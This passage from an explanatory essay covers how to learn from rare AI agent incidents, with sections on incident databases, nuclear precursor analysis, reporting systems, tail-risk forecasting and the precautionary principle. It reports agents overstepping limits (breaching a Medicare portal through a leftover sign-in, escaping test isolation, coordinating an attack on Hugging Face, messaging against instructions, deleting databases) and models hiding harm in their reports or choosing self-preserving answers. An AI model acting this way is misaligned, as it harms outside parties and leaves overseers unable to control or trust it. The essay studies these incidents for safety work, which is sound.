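| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | No count | Too little information | Whether actual harm occurred |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures | No count | No separate count | A scale from 1 to 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents | At least 38, by broad class | No count | The type of harm |
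| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed runs | No count | Only within the test run | Whether the task failed |

The best test of the argument about rare harms would be to count the incidents that were both unprecedented and irreversible, but nobody can do that from these data.

### Agents that enter other people's systems

OpenAI has published cases in which agents harmed people who weren't using them. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to a Fortune article that month. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the breach unacceptable.

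Wang and colleagues built a simulation in which the browser still holds a sign-in for the portal's restricted area. Five current models used that sign-in to enter the area in 14 of 15 sessions, and entered in none of the 30 control sessions. The breach was new to the public record, but if the simulation is accurate, it was not unusual behavior for an agent in that situation.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the investigations, some agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found they could reach agents in other test environments, which should have been isolated, and one of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined the attack, which reached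 internal datasets and service credentials.

A simulation of the first step suggests that a written rule would not have been enough. Of 50 agents that couldn't finish their task without help, 39 posted on a shared board even though their instructions forbade them to message other agents.

These harms differ from a deleted database because no backup can undo a leak and because the victims hadn't deployed the agents. The victims therefore had no agent incidents of their own to learn from and no say in the agents' rules. In the Medicare case, the delay in telling the government kept others from learning about the breach for about three months.

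*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. These scores are useful warning signs, but they don't measure the size of the harm. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

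### Who reports, and when

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which draws on cases that people describe on social media. This can uncover incidents that companies never announce, but the count depends on how many incidents users notice and post, as well as on how many occur.

Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents a month, and users notice half of them and report 2% of those in posts, so the count is 10. If a famous case then leads users to report 6%, the count rises to 30 although the agents behave as before. Crane's post could have had this effect, since it asked other customers with similar experiences to contact him.

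Selective reporting also distorts how severe the incidents look. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than an overwritten file, while a company facing a lawsuit may keep quiet about something much worse. Users can't report harm they haven't noticed, and agents sometimes hide it. In the ROGUE-AI simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Early posts can also make a loss look permanent when it isn't. Crane's did because it appeared before Railway recovered the data.

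Collections that use many sources have related problems. Kumar and colleagues found that one security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. The share of records with actual harm was 24%, but it rose to 40% once they excluded the ten largest sources. They warn that their records can't be used to estimate failure rates. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

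The same caution applies to trends. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more and journalists paid them more attention. Without knowing how many actions the agents took, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to the increase.

### No catastrophe so far

No recorded agent incident is a one-shot catastrophe. The deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were serious, but all three businesses apparently got their data back. The known breaches did not cause damage on the scale of harm C, the $100 billion failure in the invented fleet. The absence of such an event from the record is evidence that today's agents do not cause catastrophes frequently, because one that large would be hard to hide.

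A clean record is much weaker evidence that the risk is negligible, because the bound it puts on the risk depends on how many actions the world's agents have taken, which nobody knows. Some of the good outcomes also depended on luck. Grigorev didn't know about the snapshot that saved his courses, and for more than a day Railway could not tell Crane whether his data still existed.

The access agents had at the time also limited the harm they could do. Most recorded failures involve agents working on their own users' code and data, where the largest possible loss is usually one company's. An agent that can enter a government portal or join hundreds of others in an attack could do much more damage, but the public record of such agents covers only a few months.

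## Can near misses, shared records or simulated failures stand in for incidents?

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem to companies that run AI agents. Damage to a reactor's core is rare and irreversible, so a regulator that learned only from such accidents would learn very little and very late. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore studied precursors, events in which some of a plant's safeguards failed but others held. Its method is probably the most developed way of learning from near misses.

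### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculates the probability that each event would have ended in core damage. Analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts from something that has gone wrong and splits at each remaining safeguard, with one branch if it works and another if it fails.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists an event at the Beaver Valley plant in July 1978. An electrical fault shut down the reactor, and about four minutes later the plant lost its outside power supply. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs electricity for cooling. Both emergency diesel generators started, but one of them failed. Suppose the other generator had a 5% chance of failing too, and that there was then a 10% chance that nobody would restore power in time. (Both figures are invented.)

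| Second generator | Power restored in time? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.95 | Core safe |
| Fails | Yes | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | Core safe |
| Fails | No | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | Core damage |

On these figures, the event had a 1 in 200 chance of ending in core damage. The NRC's estimate was about 1 in 170. If both generators had been working at the start, core damage would have required both to fail, and the chance would have been 1 in 4,000. A record of outcomes alone would not show that difference, because the core was safe in either case.

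The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If the first failed because of bad fuel that both used, the second would be much more likely to fail, and the event should get a higher score.

The programme also scores faults that had no consequences. Suppose a test reveals that a generator has been broken for a month at a plant that loses outside power once every 30 years on average. The chance of losing power in that month was 1 in 360, and the broken generator raised the risk of core damage after a power loss from 0.025% to 0.5%. The fault therefore added about 1.3 in 100,000 to the risk of core damage. The NRC counts anything above 1 in a million as a precursor, so it would count this fault, even though a record of incidents would never include it. GitLab's failed backups were a fault of this kind.

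Analysts can also use precursors to estimate how often accidents are likely to happen. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the programme's first study found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and estimated one severe core-damage accident per 435 years of reactor operation. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was one per 6,250 years. Sattison attributes the improvement partly to more reliable systems and added protective features, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because its methods kept changing.

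Near misses could shorten the wait for evidence about harm C, the $100 billion failure in the invented fleet. Suppose one last safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 actions that would otherwise cause C. The company would have a near miss to study about every ten days, while C itself would still take 27 years on average. But if no safeguard can stop those actions, there are no near misses, and the company gets no warning before C happens.

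### What the NRC has that agent companies lack

A programme like this depends on complete reporting. US law requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps inspectors at each plant, so Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. The first study drew on about 19,400 reports. Most reports turn out to be unimportant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, of which the programme screened out 141 and analysed 24.

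Analysts who use precursors also have to imagine accidents beforehand, because they can score an event only by finding its place in a possible accident sequence. The NRC's first event trees came after a large 1975 study had worked out such sequences. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. By 1997 it set aside none.

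A warning helps only if someone is looking for it. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC now estimates that this event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The NRC did not set up the precursor programme until that summer.

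Agent companies have no comparable map. To score the near miss on the computing cluster that Anthropic described, an engineer would need to know how often the guardrail misses such destructive commands and whether any other safeguard would have stopped them. The company could estimate the guardrail's miss rate by testing it on similar commands. A service restart that caused no trouble is much harder to score, because it looks like a success unless the engineer knows that a hospital network depends on that service and happened to have a spare connection that day.

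### Heinrich's triangle

A small failure is a useful warning only if it could have developed into a large one. Many safety managers have assumed that small failures generally could. The idea goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injuries at the top, and many have concluded that a company can reduce the accidents at the top by reducing those at the bottom.

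Wei and Heim (2025) similarly argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

The ratios alone don't support this conclusion. The invented fleet also has a triangle, with 10 million overwritten files (harm A) and 1,000 lost databases (harm B) for every case of harm C, but the three harms may have no causes in common. A rule that eliminated harm A would prevent more than 99.9% of the fleet's incidents but only 0.1% of its expected loss.

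Evidence from industry is mixed on whether minor injuries predict deaths. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refining processes were safe. The precautions that prevent falls and cuts do nothing to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common when fewer accidents were recorded, although unreported minor injuries could explain some of that pattern. But Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that minor injuries at a site helped predict later deaths there.

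The triangle probably works best within one kind of accident. A worker who slips on a wet ladder may bruise an arm or die, and keeping the ladder dry prevents both. An agent that deletes whatever matches a vague request may destroy a scratch file or the only copy of a database. The NRC's analysts have to trace the particular steps from the small failure to the large one, rather than rely on a general ratio. If they can't find such steps, the event gets no score, however often it happens.

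### Near misses that make people bolder

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz suggested that organisations can learn from very rare events by studying a single event in more detail, since it contains many smaller decisions and experiences, and by treating near misses and simulations as histories that could easily have been real. They also noted that near misses are ambiguous, because when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

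Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people often take near misses as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same each time, yet people rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier missions had come through similar weather by luck were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

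How a near miss is described can change this reaction. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer risks when the description made clear how close the event had come to disaster. An engineer who sees a thousand guardrail log entries marked "blocked" may conclude that the guardrail can handle anything and give the agents more access. An entry that names what the command would have destroyed, and what else would have stopped it, gives the engineer a better idea of the remaining margin. A numerical score like the NRC's also helps, because people are unlikely to mistake a score of 1 in 170 for a success.

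### What companies gain by sharing records

Companies can also get evidence sooner by sharing incident reports. Suppose 100 companies each run agents that make 100,000 tool calls a day. At the rate in the invented fleet, each company would wait nearly three years on average to lose its first customer database (harm B). If each adopted a rule only after its own first loss, they would lose 100 databases before all had the rule, at a cost of $100 million. If they shared every report immediately and all adopted the rule after the first loss, they would lose one database, after about ten days.

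This benefit is very large, but much of it depends on how quickly a report reaches the other companies. If that took 90 days, their agents would destroy about nine more databases in the meantime. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after a similar delay.

Sharing incident records can't prevent the first case of a particular harm, because other companies learn about it only after the damage is done. Sharing helps when each loss is small enough for the companies to bear as a group and most of them haven't yet had that kind of loss.

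When companies use the same model, sharing records also helps less with smaller harms, because a flaw may affect all of them before any can report it, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. A hundred reports of such an event are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all describe one cause. But a shared model also makes one company's lesson more likely to apply to another. Companies could keep that advantage and avoid some of the danger by adopting new models at different times, so that early users can warn later ones.

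### Who would report AI incidents, and to whom

Public collections such as the Agent Incident Registry already pool some evidence, but only what reaches the public. Wei and Heim argue that independent databases lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from a case. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, to see which approaches might suit AI.

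Companies may be reluctant to report their mistakes to a system that can punish them. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by sending reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a similar system for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

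AI may turn out more like the railways. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. Failures can also happen in any industry that uses a model, so the people who know about them don't share a profession the way pilots do. Customers may not know where to send a report. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. This suggests that the company selling an agent would receive most reports about it and have to pass them on.

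Governments can require reports instead. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union did so for general-purpose AI in July 2025. China requires AI services to give users a way to report problems, and the EU's AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

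Reporting requirements can work, but their wording matters. Wei and Heim cite research in which laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer complaints about data breaches.

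In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm that has already occurred, so a rule based on those reports comes after the first loss. Wei and Heim therefore recommend voluntary channels for near misses too, and report broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting one. For serious incidents they suggest a short early report, with the details to follow, which would let other companies hear of a failure sooner.

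A report also has to contain enough information to identify the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. They divide causes into the agent's design, the circumstances in which it worked and errors in its reasoning. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the surrounding program didn't show it all of the error messages. Somebody who saw only the result might write a rule telling the agent to be more careful, and the failure would recur.

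### Forecasting failures from tests

Researchers can also try to produce failures on purpose before customers encounter them, but a rare failure may not appear in the tests either. Jones and colleagues work around this by measuring how close each test came to producing the failure.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one another time. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. A test that records only one answer to each query may find no failures, even though some queries would fail once in a thousand attempts and others once in a billion. When the behaviour is a particular dangerous sentence, researchers can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's probabilities for each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

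Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will include some with even higher probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same fraction. They named their method "Gumbel-tail" after a probability distribution that describes the largest values in big samples.

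Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The elicitation probability that one query in 100 reaches is one in a million, and the one that one query in 1,000 reaches is one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log *Q* has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it goes on falling by a third, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of queries (*n*) | −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
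|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

This invented example uses two points, but Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Like the NRC's event trees, their method uses information from cases that ended safely. The rule of three would use only the fact that no test had failed.

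They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, this fell to 72%, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average queries. This is an important advantage in a safety test, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

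The method also gave fairly accurate forecasts of how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

### Making the model worse to measure it better

A model can express the same dangerous advice in many ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the probability of the advice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity as it writes, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much more often it gives harmful answers than the original.

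The correction is called importance sampling. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 attempts, the original would probably give none and the unsafe version about 250. If each of those 250 answers is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The total is 0.05 harmful answers in 500 attempts, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate.

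In their tests, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They also showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%.

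Phi-4, a language model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the request in 25 ordinary ways, the chance rose to 19% for the version Phi-4 was most likely to answer. A model's response to one wording is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to another. But after measuring 30% of the rephrased queries, they could predict the highest risk among the other 70% fairly reliably, because both groups came from the same source.

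That last condition limits both methods. They forecast what happens when a model receives many more queries of the kind in the test. Neither was tested on a change in the kind of query, which can change as customers find new uses for an agent and attackers adapt to its defences. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to the invented fleet's 900 million calls in 90 days would mean nearly six. They expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, but it hasn't been checked there.

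Applying these methods to agents raises further difficulties. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from fairly small models, and their method requires access to the model's internal workings. They describe an extension to longer exchanges, but it would need a simulated user. The method also relies on a second model to recognise harm in the answer, which is reasonable for a bomb recipe but not for a command whose danger depends on where it runs. These methods can estimate how often an agent will issue a given command, but somebody still has to know which commands would be disastrous, and where.

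### Rules for failures that a model imagines

A language model might supply some of that knowledge, since it was trained on accounts of many accidents. The paper on *AIR*, the system whose rules reduced repeated incidents in the first section, tests this. The researchers gave GPT-5 a description of an agent and its tools, three rules written by developers, and examples of risky tasks. They then asked it to write rules for each category of risk and used those rules without correcting them.

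The table compares these rules with rules people wrote for the same three kinds of agent. The two sets come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little.

| Agent | Incidents that people's rules detected | Incidents that GPT-5's rules detected |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 100% | 96.0% |
| Uses a web browser | 93.6% | 88.6% |

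GPT-5's rules did well for something that takes minutes to produce, but for the coding agent they missed about 86 of 557 incidents. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which doesn't cover other dangerous objects. Others were too vague. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire doesn't identify which actions are dangerous, so it produces more false alarms. Some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

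GPT-5 also saw examples from the same task collections that the researchers used for the test, so the failures weren't purely imagined. The result is good evidence that a model can generalise from a few examples to similar cases. But *AIR* reports that a very different kind of risk usually needs another rule, and the experiment didn't test whether GPT-5 could think of a kind of risk that nobody had shown it.

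These rules also wouldn't have prevented the first loss. They run after each action and check whether it has caused harm, so that the agent can limit the damage. *AIR* doesn't write a rule to block an action until an incident has occurred. This works for spilled coffee, which the robot can wipe up, but most of the coding agent's incidents were of kinds it couldn't repair, such as posting private files online. GPT-5 could just as easily have written blocking rules at the start, but some would have forbidden harmless actions, and there would have been no incidents yet to show which rules were worth keeping.

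## When is it reasonable to forbid what has never gone wrong?

Anyone who writes a blocking rule before the first incident cannot justify it with past incidents. The usual defence is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The principle has appeared in treaties on health and the environment since the 1980s. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper from the American think tank AEI, also identifies it as a basis for US drug approval and the European Union's AI Act.

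### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

A company that followed the declaration couldn't reject a precaution against harm C, the $100 billion failure in the invented fleet, merely because C had never happened. It could still reject the precaution as too expensive, and the declaration offers no way to judge cost-effectiveness when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, reports a common complaint that such versions of the principle are trivial, since nobody demands certainty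 before taking a precaution. But a guardrail with a recurrence threshold of five comes close to requiring certainty, because it produces no rule until enough incidents have accumulated.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious, and the statement sets no condition about cost. Whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. The company's 90 clean days would fall far short of meeting that burden for C.

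### Versions with conditions

Several scholars have looked for a position between these two. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles, one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophes. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advises them to accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, which he calls buying an "option". A two-day delay before a deletion takes effect is one such option.

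For harm B, the destruction of a customer's database, the company would need this principle mainly at the start. After 90 days it would have about nine losses on record and could compare the cost of the delay with an expected loss of $100,000 a day. For harm C, it would continue to need the principle because its ignorance would last. The option would also have to take a different form, since a delay after the damage is useless. The company could keep agents away from shared systems until somebody has found out what depends on them.

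Sunstein's principle for catastrophes calls for special precautions against the worst case. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. The principle covers C but not B, at least from society's point of view.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd, because a person who followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner, who takes the conditions from John Rawls, thinks it reasonable only when three things are true:

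1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.

Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, which excludes disasters that somebody has simply made up.

Harm C meets the first and third conditions, and whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. The company gives up little if it can exclude C by keeping agents away from a few shared services, but if it has to shut down the whole fleet, it gives up nearly everything and maximin no longer applies. Harm B fails the first condition for the company, which can estimate the rate from its own losses. But a customer with one database may have no idea of the rate, could go out of business if the database disappeared, and can keep a copy elsewhere cheaply. Gardiner's conditions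 therefore justify applying maximin to harm B for the customer but not for the company.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing, among the consistent precautions, the one that does least damage to other things people value.

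One version that Steel considers would restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. C has such a mechanism, since an agent could restart a service without knowing that a hospital network depends on it. But forbidding agents to restart anything would fail the consistency test, because servers often have to restart to install a security update, and without the update an attacker could take down the same network. A rule that an engineer must approve restarts of shared services would pass, and limiting it to services that many people depend on would make it more efficient.

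| Version | Harm B (a customer's database) | Harm C (a system many depend on) |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Take cost-effective precautions now | The same, but nobody can say which are cost-effective |
| Wingspread Statement | Take precautions, with no limit on cost | The same |
| Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm | Pay for an option until the losses reveal the rate | Pay for an option for as long as the rate is unknown |
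| Sunstein's principle for catastrophes | Does not apply | Guard against the worst case |
| Gardiner's maximin | Reasonable for the customer, not for the company | Reasonable if the company gives up little |
| Steel's proportionality | Choose the least costly consistent precaution | The same, which excludes a ban that could cause a similar disaster |

All these versions can support a cheap precaution against C, but they disagree about an expensive one. If the precaution costs $5 million a day, it is worth the money at the rate in the table, where it prevents an expected loss of $10 million a day. At a tenth of that rate, the expected loss is only $1 million a day. The Wingspread Statement would require the precaution at either rate. Gardiner's conditions probably wouldn't, since $5 million a day is a lot to give up. Under the Rio Declaration, the answer depends on the true rate, which nobody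 knows.

### Risks on every side

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing protects patients from dangerous new drugs but also delays drugs that would save lives. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid an action, a regulator may neither approve a new drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, especially new or vivid ones.

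The company would have the same trouble with the Wingspread Statement, because each precaution carries its own risk. A rule against deleting old customer records leaves them exposed to theft. Shutting down the agents puts people back in charge of the databases, and people also delete data by mistake, as when someone at GitLab emptied the wrong directory.

The objection is much weaker against a narrow rule. If an agent waits two days before deleting a database, the worst result is usually a storage bill, which is far less serious than losing the database. Almost every choice has risks on both sides, but they are often very unequal. Steel's consistency test also addresses the objection directly by excluding precautions that the same principle would forbid. But to apply the test, somebody has to look for the dangers that a precaution creates, and they may miss some.

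### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). The paper treats the principle as a rule for choosing between actions and calls any outcome beyond some chosen level of harm "fatal". The decision-maker can judge some outcomes more likely than others but has no numerical probabilities. In the more general of its two theorems, these four conditions contradict each other:

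1. Precaution: suppose two acts can each lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither possibility is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, the decision-maker prefers the other.
2. The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the decision-maker doesn't prefer the other.
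4. Total order: the decision-maker can rank all the acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem explains the Archimedean condition with an example adapted from Steel. A gamble has four possible outcomes, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a 25% probability. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

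Peterson gives up the first condition because the last three look reasonable. People could still use the precautionary principle to decide what to believe or to set general requirements for how they make decisions, but not to choose between actions.

Suppose the company can give its agents narrow or broad access to outside systems. Either way, the outcome for the year could be a large saving, a small saving or harm C. Broad access raises the chance of C from 1% to 3%, but it also makes the large saving more likely. If that increase in the chance of C counts as sufficient, the precaution condition requires narrow access, no matter how much more likely broad access makes the large saving. Anyone who would accept broad access in even one such case must reject the condition.

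Stewart (2025) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that this conflict alone is enough. The proof drops dominance and total order, and replaces the Archimedean condition with the assumption that the riskier act is acceptable in at least one such pair.

Boyer-Kassem had already objected that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, which a believer in the principle denies. Peterson introduced the condition for this theorem, and it isn't a standard part of decision theory. Boyer-Kassem also argued that some values can't be compared, such as an economic gain in one place and deaths in another. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson treated this as arguably the most important concern and suggested that a similar theorem might hold for such values. Stewart's proof shows that one does, since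 it doesn't require the decision-maker to rank every outcome. The proof also doesn't need an exact balance between benefits and risks, which Steel had called arbitrary when there are no numbers to work with.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the precaution condition compares acts only by the most likely way each could end fatally. In the example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. With invented numbers, one method kills the team in eight situations, each with a probability of about 5%, and the other kills it in a single situation with a probability of 10%. The condition favours the first method because 5% is less than 10%, even though that method's total risk is about 40%. This is a real fault in the original wording, but Stewart's version seems to avoid it by covering only acts with a single catastrophic outcome each.

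The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem points out that many people consider the principle most useful when nobody can, and cites the unexpected damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Stewart doubts that the principle has any interesting use without at least a rough list. The company has such a list for harm C, so the theorem applies. The theorem is less useful for failures that nobody has imagined, but it is also hard to write a rule against those.

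The theorem rules out giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe while also allowing exceptions for ordinary benefits. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves further results of this kind and adds that how to interpret them depends on one's other commitments. A company that lets agents interact with outside systems at all has probably accepted some extra chance of C in return for ordinary benefits, so it can't consistently claim to follow the strict rule.

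The precaution condition allows an exception for harms that are negligibly unlikely. C is negligibly unlikely in a single tool call, but the whole fleet has a 3.6% chance of causing it within a year, so the exception does not cover the fleet.

Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and then applying precaution. The decision-maker keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among them. Suppose engineers consider any rate for C between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁹ reasonable. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $1 billion a day. A precaution that would prevent C is worth buying under every estimate if it costs $50,000 a day, and under none if it costs $2 billion. At $1 million it is worth buying under some estimates but not others, so both options survive the first step and the decision-maker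 follows the cautious rule and takes the precaution. This seems the most useful of the proposals for C, because it needs only a range of rates and still limits what the company should pay.

### Safety through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made another argument against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover what is safe mostly by trying things. If they must prove something harmless before trying it, they lose both the benefits of new things and the knowledge that comes from small mistakes. They also spend money on dangers that never arrive, which leaves less for real ones.

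Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and to recover. He favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it, and resilience otherwise.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a city has $10 million to protect itself against 1,000 possible disasters, one of which will happen. Preventing any one of them takes $1 million, so the city can prevent ten and has a 1% chance of including the right one. If it instead spends the money on backups and emergency services that halve the damage from any disaster, it avoids 50 times as much damage on average. But if engineers can narrow the list to ten, the city can prevent all ten and avoid the entire loss, while the backups would still prevent only half.

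All this assumes that people survive their errors. The political theorist Robert Goodin had objected that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. Wildavsky answered by proposing small trials spread among many people, so that errors show up before they can do great damage. He saw this as accepting small dangers to avoid large ones.

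Even a small trial can harm most of its participants if they are all exposed before the first bad reaction appears. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) opens with a 2006 drug trial in London that left six healthy volunteers critically ill. The doctors had dosed them only minutes apart, so the first reaction came too late to protect most of the others. Agents that share a model and work at the same time have the same problem, because the first failure can come too late to stop the rest.

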